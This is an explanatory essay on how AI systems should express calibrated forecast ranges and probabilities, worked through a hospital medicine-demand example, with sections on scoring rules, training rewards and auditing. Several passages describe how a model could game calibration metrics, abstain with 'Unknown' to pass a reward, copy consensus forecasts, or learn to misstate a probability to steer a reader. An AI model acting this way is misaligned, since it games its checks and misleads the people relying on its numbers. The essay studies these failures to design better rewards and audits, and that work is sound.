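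If a company judges its assistant only on whether 95% of its 95% intervals contain the truth, the assistant can score exactly 95% without giving a single useful answer. It could answer "between zero and a billion" to 95 questions out of 100 and "between 3 and 4" to the other five, whose answers are obviously much larger than 4.

The interval score, where lower is better, removes this incentive because it penalizes width as well as misses. An honest 95% interval for the hospital's demand scores about 935 on average. "Between zero and a billion" scores a billion, and "between 3 and 4" scores about 40,000 if demand is 1,000.

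Asking for "at least 95%" coverage doesn't prevent gaming because, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out, such a test can't detect intervals that are too wide. Rewarding narrowness too strongly leads to intervals that are too narrow. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) therefore trains a model with a reward that depends on both width and coverage, and penalizes coverage that strays too far from the stated level in either direction.

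An honest forecaster can also look bad on coverage when the counts are small. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example that could describe demand for a rarely used medicine, with a 10% chance that a hospital needs no doses, a 40% chance of one, a 40% chance of two and a 10% chance of three. The ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid central 80% intervals, but their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. All four have the same expected interval score, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to choose the narrowest.

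### Ranges with no level or no fixed ends

No outcome can refute a range with no stated confidence level, such as GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for Montréal. If an assistant gives the hospital 20 plausible ranges and demand falls outside ten of them, the company can say afterwards that "plausible" meant 50%. If the assistant had said "80%" in advance, ten misses would have been strong evidence against that claim, since a calibrated forecaster would miss ten or more only about 0.3% of the time.

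A word with an official definition is better, but it can still leave a loophole. The IPCC defines "likely" with a minimum probability but no maximum, so a forecaster can make every range very wide without contradicting the definition.

A forecaster can game a range even when the confidence level is stated, if they can choose its endpoints. Demand has an 80% chance of being at most 1,168 doses, so an assistant trying to please a finance officer could give "up to 1,168" instead of "744 to 1,256". Coverage would still be 80%, but a pharmacist who ordered the top of the range would run short twice as often.

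Brehmer and Gneiting give a short proof that no score can reward all honest 80% intervals equally and leave the choice of ends to the forecaster. Suppose that in a mild flu season demand has an 80% chance of being between 700 and 1,300 and a 90% chance of being between 600 and 1,200. In a severe season, the chances are 80% and 70%. The score would have to favour 700 to 1,300 in both seasons, because the other range never has an 80% chance. But if the two seasons are equally likely and the forecaster doesn't know which is coming, both ranges have an 80% chance, so the score should reward them equally. It can't, because a score that favours 700 to 1,300 in each season also favours it on average.

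Now suppose the forecaster thinks a mild season and a severe one are equally likely. Each range's expected score is the average of its expected scores in the two seasons, so 700 to 1,300 must still come out ahead. But 600 to 1,200 now also has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the average of 90% and 70%, so the two ranges should tie, and no score can meet both requirements.

The contradiction disappears once someone specifies which quantile each end of the range should be, because then only one range is correct. The quantiles don't have to be symmetrical. For example, a hospital could ask for the 5% and 85% quantiles if the scoring penalty were 20 points for each dose by which demand fell below the range and about 6.7 points for each dose above it.

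### Letting the model pick its own level

The interval score rewards honesty at a given confidence level, but it doesn't treat all levels equally. For a normal forecast, we can calculate the difference.

Let the forecast have standard deviation σ, and let the interval extend z standard deviations on each side of the mean. Its width is 2zσ. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z. The average distance by which demand exceeds the top, counting months without a miss as zero, is

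σ × (φ(z) − zα/2).

The average distance below the bottom is the same. Adding the two and multiplying by the penalty of 2/α gives 4σφ(z)/α − 2zσ. When we add the width, the 2zσ cancels, and the expected score is

4σφ(z)/α.

That comes to about 2.5σ for a 50% interval, 3.5σ for 80% and 4.7σ for 95%. The last column of the table multiplies the score by α/2, as common weighted versions of the interval score do:

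| Level | Expected score for the hospital's forecast | After multiplying by α/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 508 | 127 |
| 80% | 702 | 70 |
| 95% | 935 | 23 |

To get a low raw score, a model should therefore choose a low level. At the extreme, it would report "1,000 to 1,000" as a 0% interval, for an expected score of 319. To get a low weighted score, it should choose the highest level it can. All these answers come from the same forecast, so the differences in score don't reflect skill.

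A worse forecaster can beat a better one by reporting intervals at a lower confidence level. If a rival's forecast has a standard deviation of 250 doses and the rival reports 50% intervals, its expected raw score is about 636 (lower is better), which beats the 702 that the hospital's model gets at 80%.

Dividing each score by its expected value for a normal forecast fixes this only if forecasts are normal. The heavier-tailed curve from earlier, which has the same 50% interval as the hospital's, would get an adjusted score of about 256 at the 50% level and 380 at the 95% level. A model with that forecast would score best by reporting the 50% interval and leaving out the tails.

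The level therefore has to be set before the answer is scored. The company could fix one level for every question or score the same set of quantiles each time. An assistant could still adapt the level to a user's costs if it followed a published rule, so that anyone who knew the costs could work out which level it should have used.

Models can game an average by choosing questions as well as levels. If an assistant may decline to answer, it can skip the medicines that are hardest to forecast. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes how to correct for this by comparing each pair of models only on the questions that both answered. A model can also neglect medicines with low demand with little effect on its average score, unless the company converts the numbers to logarithms, as QuantSightBench does. An honest 80% interval scores about 702 for the hospital's usual medicine, but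 only 7 for one with an average demand of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

### Easy thresholds and safe probabilities

The simplest way to game a directional probability is to pick an easy threshold. "There is a 99.9% chance that demand will be below 1,600" is true and will almost always look right, but the hospital needs to know about 1,200. If the score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.13 at the 1,200 threshold and 0.001 at 1,600. The user should set the threshold, or at least compare scores only between forecasts that use the same thresholds.

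A forecaster can also stay close to the base rate, which is how often the event usually happens. Suppose the chance of demand passing 1,200 is 5% in quiet months and 27% in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that forecasts 16% every month is perfectly calibrated. But the hospital should open its overflow clinic only when the chance is above 10%, so with this forecast it will open the clinic unnecessarily in quiet months, at an average cost of $2,500 a month.

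A forecaster may profit from such vagueness. If a company that staffs overflow clinics also supplied the forecast, it would double its business by saying "16%" every month. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies self-interested forecasters who must pass a calibration test, and shows that coarse forecasts like these pass as well as truthful ones do.

Common measures of calibration can even favour the vague forecaster. Expected calibration error, for example, groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gaps between each group's probability and how often the event happened. Over 18 quiet months and 18 busy ones, luck alone would give the honest forecaster an average error of about 6 percentage points. The forecaster who always said "16%" would have an average error of less than 5, because chance variation averages out more in one group of 36 months than in two groups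 of 18.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with true probabilities scattered between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same probability twice, so each forecast is its own group and has an error of at least one third. Someone who always says "50%" has an error close to zero in a large sample. Hartline and colleagues prove that on existing measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

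Their own measure avoids this by dividing the forecasts into two groups at a random cut-off. For each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the probabilities and the number of events that occurred, then averages over all possible cut-offs. No set of forecasts has a lower expected error than the honest one.

That works when a forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. With monthly forecasts, it can also lower its error by taking past outcomes into account, as *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a trick that the hospital's assistant could copy. Suppose that each month for 30 months, the assistant gives a 50% chance that demand will pass 1,000 doses, and demand does so in 18 of them. Demand is then certain to stay below 1,000 for the next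 six months. If the assistant still says "50%" in those months, its record becomes 18 out of 36, which looks perfect even though the last six forecasts were absurd.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can completely remove the incentive to do this and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. But ignoring errors small enough to be luck and adding a small penalty for squared error can make the possible gain tiny. A simpler precaution is never to judge probabilities on calibration alone. In the clinic example, the honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.122, compared with 0.134 for the one who always says "16%".

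A model can also game squared error when it can influence the event it is forecasting. For example, a model asked to answer a question and state the chance that its answer is right can reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small language models on this kind of task. When the reward depended only on the accuracy of the stated chance, one model ended up with almost no correct answers.

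Adding a reward for correct answers didn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In one version, a correct answer earned 1 point, and the model lost twice the squared error of its stated confidence. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p, then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better to give up on those questions and earn zero. On questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy was 53% for the easy ones and 10% for the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but cut it to nearly zero on another. With half the penalty, the average reward is p², so the model never gains by giving up, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

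Unless the user had fixed the threshold, a reward for calibration would encourage the hospital's assistant to change the threshold in the question it answers. The assistant can't change demand to suit its forecast.

### Choosing an average afterwards, or copying one

A forecaster who gives an unlabelled single number can decide later what it meant. For the medicine with occasional outbreaks, a model that always gives the median, 1,000 doses, misses by 434 doses on average, while a model that always gives the mean, 1,133, misses by 447. If the hospital judges the models by the square root of the average squared miss instead, the second does better, with 604 against 618. The company behind each model could therefore claim that its forecast is more accurate. Gneiting's remedy, naming the measure or the kind of average in advance, prevents this.

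Copying the consensus is harder to spot. Suppose a published forecast of the hospital's demand is typically off by 200 doses, and an assistant repeats it. The assistant's accuracy will look respectable. But a pharmacist who thinks the two forecasts are independent will expect their average to be off by only about 141 doses. The pharmacist will then order 1,181 doses, expecting a 10% chance of running short when the real chance is 18%.

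The hospital can check whether the assistant is copying forecasts that were already public by scoring how much it improves on them. The scoringutils software, for example, can divide a model's score by a baseline's, so a model that copies the baseline gets exactly 1. But an assistant may be right to agree with the consensus, so it should say where its number came from.

### Why raters can make this worse

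All these remedies depend on outcomes, but much of the feedback in training comes from people or AI judges who rate an answer before the outcome is known. A rater may well prefer "865 to 1,135" to "608 to 1,392" because the narrower range seems more useful, much as Yaniv and Foster's participants did.

Some evidence suggests that raters reward a confident tone. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On a scale from −1 to 1, winning a vote had an association of 0.10 with making more confident statements, 0.11 with being factually correct, and −0.05 with admitting limitations or uncertainty. These are small correlations in votes from 2024, and good answers may simply tend to be more confident. The paper found a similar preference for confidence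 in a second dataset about controversial topics.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and then grade another model during training. The researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, and the reward models consistently graded the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer was bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

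AI judges can have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a small Llama 3 model accepted 95% of a set of correct answers, but only 48% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". A larger Llama 3 model fell only from 95% to 92%. Such phrases didn't sway human judges, but they were judging correctness, whereas Chatbot Arena voters choose the answer they like better. The models tested were from 2024, and today's AI judges may be less biased.

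Overconfidence probably has other causes besides a preference for confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning harms calibration because it teaches models to maximize reward, whereas training on example answers teaches them to match how often things occur in the data.

None of these studies tested numerical ranges, so we don't know how much raters' preferences would narrow a demand forecast. If training made the hospital's "80%" interval just a quarter narrower, it would run from 808 to 1,192 and contain demand only 66% of the time. Raters can judge whether a forecast is clear and answers the question, but a company should check the width of the range against actual outcomes.

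### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about an event can pass a calibration test whatever happens. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that the forecaster only needs to be allowed to choose forecasts at random.

One such strategy uses the forecaster's own record. Suppose the event has happened 56% of the time after a forecast of "50%" and 53% of the time after a forecast of "60%". The first forecast has been too low and the second too high, so the forecaster picks between them at random. If the event happens, the record for "60%" improves and the record for "50%" gets worse, and if it doesn't, the reverse happens. If the forecaster randomizes with the right odds, the errors shrink towards zero over time. The random choice matters because an opponent who knew each forecast in advance could make the event happen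 whenever the forecast was low.

In 2003, Sandroni extended this result to many other tests that look only at one expert's forecasts and the outcomes, and that rarely fail a perfectly informed expert, whatever the true probabilities are. A completely ignorant expert can also produce forecasts that are likely to pass these tests, even with a limited amount of data, as Sandroni and Shmaya summarize the result in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013).

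The theorems mean that passing a calibration test doesn't prove knowledge. Failing one is still informative, so the results for the eleven overconfident models in QuantSightBench remain evidence against those models. The theorems also don't mean that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one on a proper scoring rule.

Comparing forecasters also helps. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks how often events happen after each combination of two experts' forecasts. In the clinic example, one model always gives a 16% chance that demand will pass 1,200, and the other gives either 5% or 27%. In months when the second model gives 5%, demand passes 1,200 only 5% of the time, which exposes the first model. But this test requires at least one well-informed forecaster.

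*A nonmanipulable test* shows that a test of a single expert can also work if it examines the expert's whole theory, including what they would have forecast if events had gone differently. That is a lot to ask of a human forecaster, but a company could at least give an AI model several invented demand histories and check whether its forecasts respond sensibly.

An assistant that answers unrelated questions rarely learns how its forecasts turned out, so it can't easily follow Foster and Vohra's strategy. A company that adjusts its intervals after each outcome could get a similar result by accident, bringing the coverage of its "80%" intervals to 80% even if the model's forecasts were random numbers. But those intervals would have to be very wide, which would worsen their interval score.

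## How a model could be trained to choose and fill the format

To answer the hospital well, an assistant has to give numbers that match its uncertainty. It also has to decide whether the pharmacist needs an interval, a probability or a recommended order, which is a separate skill. Researchers have trained models to state better probabilities but have done much less with ranges. Most ideas for teaching a model to choose the format are still proposals.

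### Rewarding honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the program uses a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average score by stating the true probability.

Suppose the chance that demand will pass 1,200 doses in a month is 16%, and the model makes two attempts at stating it, "16%" and "0%". The reward is minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if demand passes 1,200 and 0 if it doesn't. The "0%" answer earns 0.03 more than "16%" when demand stays below 1,200, which happens in 84% of months, and 0.29 less when demand passes 1,200. The losses are rarer but large enough that "16%" earns more on average over many questions.

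Some training methods weaken the scoring rule's incentives by changing the sizes of the gains and losses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With only two attempts, the division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. An answer of "0%" then wins 84% of the time and gets no extra penalty when it is badly wrong, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, leave out the division to preserve the incentives.

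The model also has to write its answer in a form the scoring program can read. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a penalty for malformed answers and proves that it doesn't change which forecast is best, because it is zero for every valid answer.

### Confidence in an answer

Most training for reasoning models rewards only correct answers. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs the same however confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to state its confidence q with each answer and used this reward:

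correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They prove that the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Some other proper scoring rules would not work here, such as the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If that rule replaced the squared penalty, a model that was 50% sure of its best answer would earn −0.19 on average by giving it, but could earn 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

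Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the information needed to answer them. After ordinary training for correctness, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.37. With the new reward, the gap averaged 0.03, and accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% after ordinary training. In a separate experiment on maths problems, the gap was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with ordinary training.

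The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training questions, the model's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. That is much lower, but a model whose confidence is off by an average of 21 percentage points could still badly mislead a hospital.

Rewarding calibration alone can lead a model to avoid answering. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained only on squared error answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes another approach, in which the model first writes its answer and training then rewards only the confidence it states.

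### Five scoring rules, five results

A model that forecasts demand can't change the event to suit its forecast, so more scoring rules are safe to use. Turtel and colleagues compared five of them by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They changed only the scoring rule, then tested each version on 965 other questions. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

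| Scoring rule used as the reward | Calibration error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier (squared error) | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 |

All five rules give the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but they penalize the same mistake by different amounts. A Beta rule can be thought of as adding up the losses of many hospitals that use the forecast to decide whether to open a clinic, each with its own ratio of cost to loss. The rule's two parameters determine how common each ratio is.

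Beta(8,8) puts about 1,300 times as much weight on a ratio of 50% as on our hospital's overflow clinic's ratio of 10%. A model trained with it gains almost nothing by learning to tell a 5% chance from a 15% one. Only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so low probabilities mattered a lot. This probably explains why Beta(8,8) improved calibration so little.

The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, because the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. They also used the same training settings for every rule, so Beta(8,8) might do better with settings chosen for it.

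A company that knows its assistant is overconfident could also try a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards like this, and others that penalize underconfidence more. Under all of them, a model still gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but in experiments the models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

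### Training ranges

Training a model to give one accurate number can make its uncertainty harder to see. If the reward is minus the squared error of each attempt, the best strategy is to give the mean every time, even when the outcome is very uncertain. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score all the attempts at a question together:

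score = −(average distance from the true value) + ½ × (average distance between attempts)

The second average includes each attempt's zero distance from itself. Each attempt's reward is the amount by which the score would fall without it.

In their example, the true value is 5 and the model's three attempts are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error gives 8 the worst reward because it is farthest from 5. But the three attempts together score −0.89, and without the 8 they would score −1.25, so the 8 earns 0.36. Without the 3, they would score −1.00, so the 3 earns only 0.11. The 3 adds little because 4 is also below the true value, while 8 is the only attempt above it.

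Park and colleagues used this reward to train a small model to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules. The share of true values that fell inside its 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 42 points after training on squared error and 15 after ordinary fine-tuning. All three figures include the same statistical correction to the spread of each model's answers, so training alone doesn't account for the 3-point result.

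Park and colleagues derived those intervals by asking the model each question 32 times and measuring how much its answers varied, rather than by having it state them. An assistant could do the same without showing the user, but every forecast would take much more computation. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it estimates quantiles from the model's internal activity. However, this method learns to reproduce the spread of the model's own answers, so if those answers vary too little, the quantiles will be too close together.

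*GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closer to training a model to state a range. Its model gives probabilities for eight bands of possible speed-up in a computer program. One of the rewards accounts for the order of the bands, so it penalises probability in a band next to the correct one less than probability in a distant band. A hospital's assistant could similarly give probabilities for bands of 100 doses, and a program could turn them into an approximate interval at any confidence level.

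A company could reward several intervals at once with the weighted interval score. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, ask models for a median and 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. If S₅₀, S₈₀ and S₉₀ are the Winkler scores of those intervals, the combined score is

(½ × |outcome − median| + 0.25 × S₅₀ + 0.10 × S₈₀ + 0.05 × S₉₀) / 3.5

Lower scores are better. The weight for an interval at level 1 − α is α/2, so each dose by which demand falls outside an interval counts equally at every level before the final division. If demand is 1,300, the hospital's forecast scores about 146. The model must always give all three intervals, so it can't improve its score by picking a convenient level.

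However, the weighted interval score gives the model only a weak incentive to correct the width. If the model uses a standard deviation of 153 doses instead of 200, which makes it about as overconfident as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in QuantSightBench, its expected score worsens only from 91 to 93.5. The score varies far more with the outcome, since even a forecast with the correct standard deviation scores 43 when demand is exactly 1,000 doses and 146 when it is 1,300. A company would therefore need many questions with known answers to train the width reliably.

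No published experiment seems to have clearly used an interval score to reward a language model's stated ranges. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved two models' numerical forecasts on a measure based on the weighted interval score. But the reward they define is 1 if the outcome the model considers most likely happens and 0 otherwise, so it isn't clear that training rewarded the intervals directly. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* includes the weighted interval score in a reward, but for a model that analyses tables of data. That model's intervals are also for an average, so they are more like the hospital's interval for long-run demand than the one for next month.

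Training a model to give several numbers may also affect the rest of its answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three possible diagnoses, each with a probability. The list took less than half as much text as asking for one diagnosis three times. But the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one. On two other tasks, the first answer was at least as accurate as the single-answer model's.

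A company might not need to retrain its model, since Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct intervals after the model had produced them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for a comparison between training with proper scores and correcting the output afterwards, using the same model, data and computing power. For ranges, that comparison would show whether training improves the forecasts enough to justify its cost.

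### What the developers' documents ask for

Large AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a company could put a rule about ranges in one of them. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. For the hospital, that information would presumably include the confidence level of any range.

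Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than they have.

None of these principles determines which confidence level to use. An assistant could follow them all by giving the hospital a 50%, 80% or 95% interval, as long as the interval was honest and the level was clear. The principles do count against ranges with no level, such as GPT-5.1's for Montréal.

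### A written rule or human ratings

The simplest way to teach a model which format to use would be a written rule, such as "When someone asks for an uncertain quantity, give a median and an 80% interval, and state the level. If they name a threshold, give the chance of passing it. If they give their costs, recommend an amount." The company could write example answers, train the model on them, and use another model to check whether new answers follow the rule.

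The checker could detect that an answer lacks a confidence level without knowing next month's demand. But a model could pass this check by writing "80%" next to ranges that contain the truth only 60% of the time. A written rule can therefore be used to teach a model the format, but training it to give accurate numbers requires a separate reward based on outcomes.

A rule also can't cover every request. If a pharmacist asks, "Will 1,200 be enough, and if not, how many should I get?", the answer should probably include a probability and a recommended order. A model that follows the rule too literally might also give an interval, which would lengthen the answer without helping the pharmacist.

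Human raters could handle such cases better. They can tell whether an answer addresses the question and whether a busy pharmacist could use it. They are less suited to choosing the confidence level, partly because they may reward confidence before anyone knows the outcome. Önkal and Bolger's students also consistently preferred 95% intervals, whether or not they had the right width. Training on such preferences could teach an assistant to give 95% intervals even if 80% intervals led to better orders.

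Raters could instead choose an order, learn the actual demand and then rate the answer. This would make the ratings more relevant. But one lucky month could make a bad answer look good, so the company would need many forecasts and patient raters.

### Rewarding the result of a simulated decision

A company could train the model by simulating a pharmacist who acts on each answer, instead of asking people which format they like. The model would receive a question and some demand records, choose a format and write its answer. A program would then place the simulated pharmacist's order, reveal the demand and calculate the cost. The reward would be minus that cost. This is a proposal, and the experiments above did not test it for choosing a confidence level.

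Suppose the simulated pharmacist always orders the top of the range. Each leftover dose wastes $10, and the emergency price is equally likely to be $40, $100 or $400 a dose. The average monthly cost of ordering too many or too few is about $6,720 if the model always gives the 50% interval, $4,270 with the 80% interval and $4,260 with the 95% interval. Training on this reward would quickly steer the model away from 50% intervals for this kind of reader, but the rewards for 80% and 95% would be nearly equal. A slightly different mix of prices could make either one better.

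The model could do better still by finding out the price. If it gives the 50% interval when the price is $40, the 80% interval when it is $100 and the 95% interval when it is $400, the average cost falls to about $3,580. Knowing the price therefore saves almost $700 a month. If the program charged the model $20 per question, to represent the pharmacist's time, the model would still have a strong incentive to ask about the price, but none to ask about things that didn't affect the order.

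A simulation with only one kind of reader is a poor test of a model's honesty. The manager of the overflow clinic should open it whenever the chance of passing 1,200 is above 10%, so a model would earn the same reward for saying "16%" or "90%". The simulation should therefore include readers with many different costs, who would act at different probabilities.

Tan and colleagues prove a related result for quizzes in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses an amount that varies from quiz to quiz. If a program uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to answer, and rewards the model for its total score across all possible penalties, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

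The weighted interval score works in much the same way. Apart from its scale, it equals the total loss for seven pharmacists who each order a different quantile. They range from one for whom a leftover dose is 19 times as bad as a missing one to one for whom the reverse is true. So a company that trained a model on this score would already be training it to serve a range of simulated readers, though not to choose the format.

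### Where a simulation could go wrong

Real people may not act like the simulated pharmacist, who orders the top of the range. If they order the middle instead, their excess cost at an emergency price of $100 averages about $7,980 a month whether the model gives a 50%, 80% or 95% interval, so training the model to choose a confidence level doesn't help them. Telling them "Order 1,256 doses" would cut that cost by more than half, but a model trained with the simulated pharmacist would not learn to say this.

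Another language model could play the pharmacist, but it might not behave like one either. The models in *Large Language Newsvendor* tended to order close to average demand even when the costs justified ordering much more. Simulated readers would be better based on orders that real pharmacists placed after seeing different formats. Nobody seems to have collected such data for 50%, 80% and 95% ranges written in sentences.

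A more accurate simulation creates a different danger, because the model could learn to exploit readers' mistakes. Suppose the chance of demand passing 1,200 is 12%, but the manager opens the clinic only when the stated chance is above 15%. Sarma and colleagues' participants were too slow to act by about this proportion. Keeping the clinic closed costs $12,000 on average and opening it costs $10,000, so the model can save the hospital an average of $2,000 by saying "16%". The reward would teach the model to lie, and would do so more reliably if the simulation copied the manager's mistake more accurately.

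Ranges have the same problem. If the simulated pharmacist always orders the top of the range, training doesn't reward the model for an accurate lower end or confidence level. When the emergency price is $400, the model could write "608 to 1,392, with 80% confidence". The pharmacist would order the right amount, but a finance officer reading the same answer would infer a standard deviation of about 306 doses and a 26% chance of passing 1,200, when the real chance is 16%.

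The company could reduce this danger by having the model settle the numbers before it chooses the format. The model would first give a full set of quantiles, which the company would train only against actual outcomes, using a score such as the weighted interval score. The model would then choose a format, and an ordinary program would fill it in from the stored quantiles. The simulated pharmacist's costs would affect only the choice of format, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing 12% to 16%.

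This two-stage design is also a proposal, but Chen and colleagues have used a similar separation for another purpose. In their system, one group of agents searches for evidence and another makes the forecast. They save the evidence first and then train only the forecasting agents, so these agents can't improve their score by finding an article that reveals the answer.

A model that reports its numbers honestly could still steer readers by choosing which ones to show. It might tell the manager about the 12% chance of passing 1,200 but leave out the 10% threshold, or emphasize the top of an interval because that leads to a larger order. The company should therefore reward the model for helping both readers who know their costs and understand the answer and readers who make typical mistakes. The model shouldn't give an answer that helps only readers who misunderstand it.

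The costs in the simulation would also shape the assistant's behaviour. If most of the simulated hospitals faced expensive shortages, the assistant could learn to give high figures to everyone, including a clinic that can borrow doses from next door. A written default of 80% for users who haven't given their costs would limit this. The company could first use simulated readers only to compare formats, and reward the model for those readers' results only after testing the simulation against real orders.

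## How to audit the ranges an AI gives

However a company trains its assistant, someone has to check that its intervals are calibrated. Before anyone knows the answers, the auditor should log each question's exact wording, the date, the model version, the confidence level and both ends of the interval. If the auditor also asks for the median and a few other quantiles, the same log can be used to test several confidence levels. The log should include every question the auditor planned to ask, even those the model declined, because otherwise someone could quietly drop the misses. If a third party keeps a copy, nobody can edit the forecasts later without being caught.

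Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can go wrong. A model may know about events after its official training cutoff, and a search engine restricted to old articles may return pages that have since been updated. The question can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions already settled can deduce that the answer is no.

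This advantage is hard to remove afterwards. The usual check for leaked answers is whether a model does better on older questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that pattern in four of five leading models, even on questions settled after the models' training data ended. The answers couldn't have been in that data, but the data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months. A leak that moves a forecast only halfway to the truth still halves the error and cuts the squared error by three-quarters.

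The auditor also has to decide in advance what will count as the answer. "Montréal's population in 2027" could mean the city or the metropolitan area, and the first official estimate or a later revision. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determined the answers. If 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong and all of those fell outside the intervals, a calibrated model's 80% intervals would appear to miss 24% of the time instead of 20%. Its 95% intervals would appear to miss 9.75% of the time, almost double the true 5%.

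### How many cases each level needs

Suppose a model's intervals are 1.5 times too narrow, which is between the errors of the best and worst models in QuantSightBench. If the model's errors follow a normal curve, its 50%, 80% and 95% intervals will contain the true value about 35%, 61% and 81% of the time. The auditor wants a test that has at most a 5% chance of failing a calibrated model and at least an 80% chance of failing this one.

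The table shows how many resolved forecasts that takes, and how many are needed for intervals that are 1.5 times too wide. The normal approximation is a quick formula. The exact figures are the smallest sample sizes that meet both conditions, calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of misses.

| Error | Level | True coverage | Cases (approximate) | Cases (exact) | Result that fails the model |
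|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 50% | 35% | 64 | 69 | 42 or more misses |
| Too narrow | 80% | 61% | 31 | 36 | 12 or more misses |
| Too narrow | 95% | 81% | 24 | 28 | 4 or more misses |
| Too wide | 50% | 69% | 42 | 44 | 16 or fewer misses |
| Too wide | 80% | 95% | 35 | 37 | 3 or fewer misses |
| Too wide | 95% | 99.7% | 76 | 59 | No misses |

Intervals at the 50% level need the most cases to reveal overconfidence, because the number of misses varies most by chance at that level. Gelman argues that they are the easiest to check, which is true of the arithmetic. The 95% level is best for catching intervals that are too narrow but worst for catching ones that are too wide, because even a calibrated model misses so rarely that a drop in misses is hard to see.

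To catch either error, an auditor needs 69 cases at the 50% level, 37 at 80% and 59 at 95%, which is a good argument for 80%. The hospital's three years of monthly forecasts would be just enough to catch intervals that are 1.5 times too narrow. Smaller errors take more cases to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals in QuantSightBench were about 1.3 times too narrow, and an auditor would need roughly 67 cases to detect that at the 80% level.

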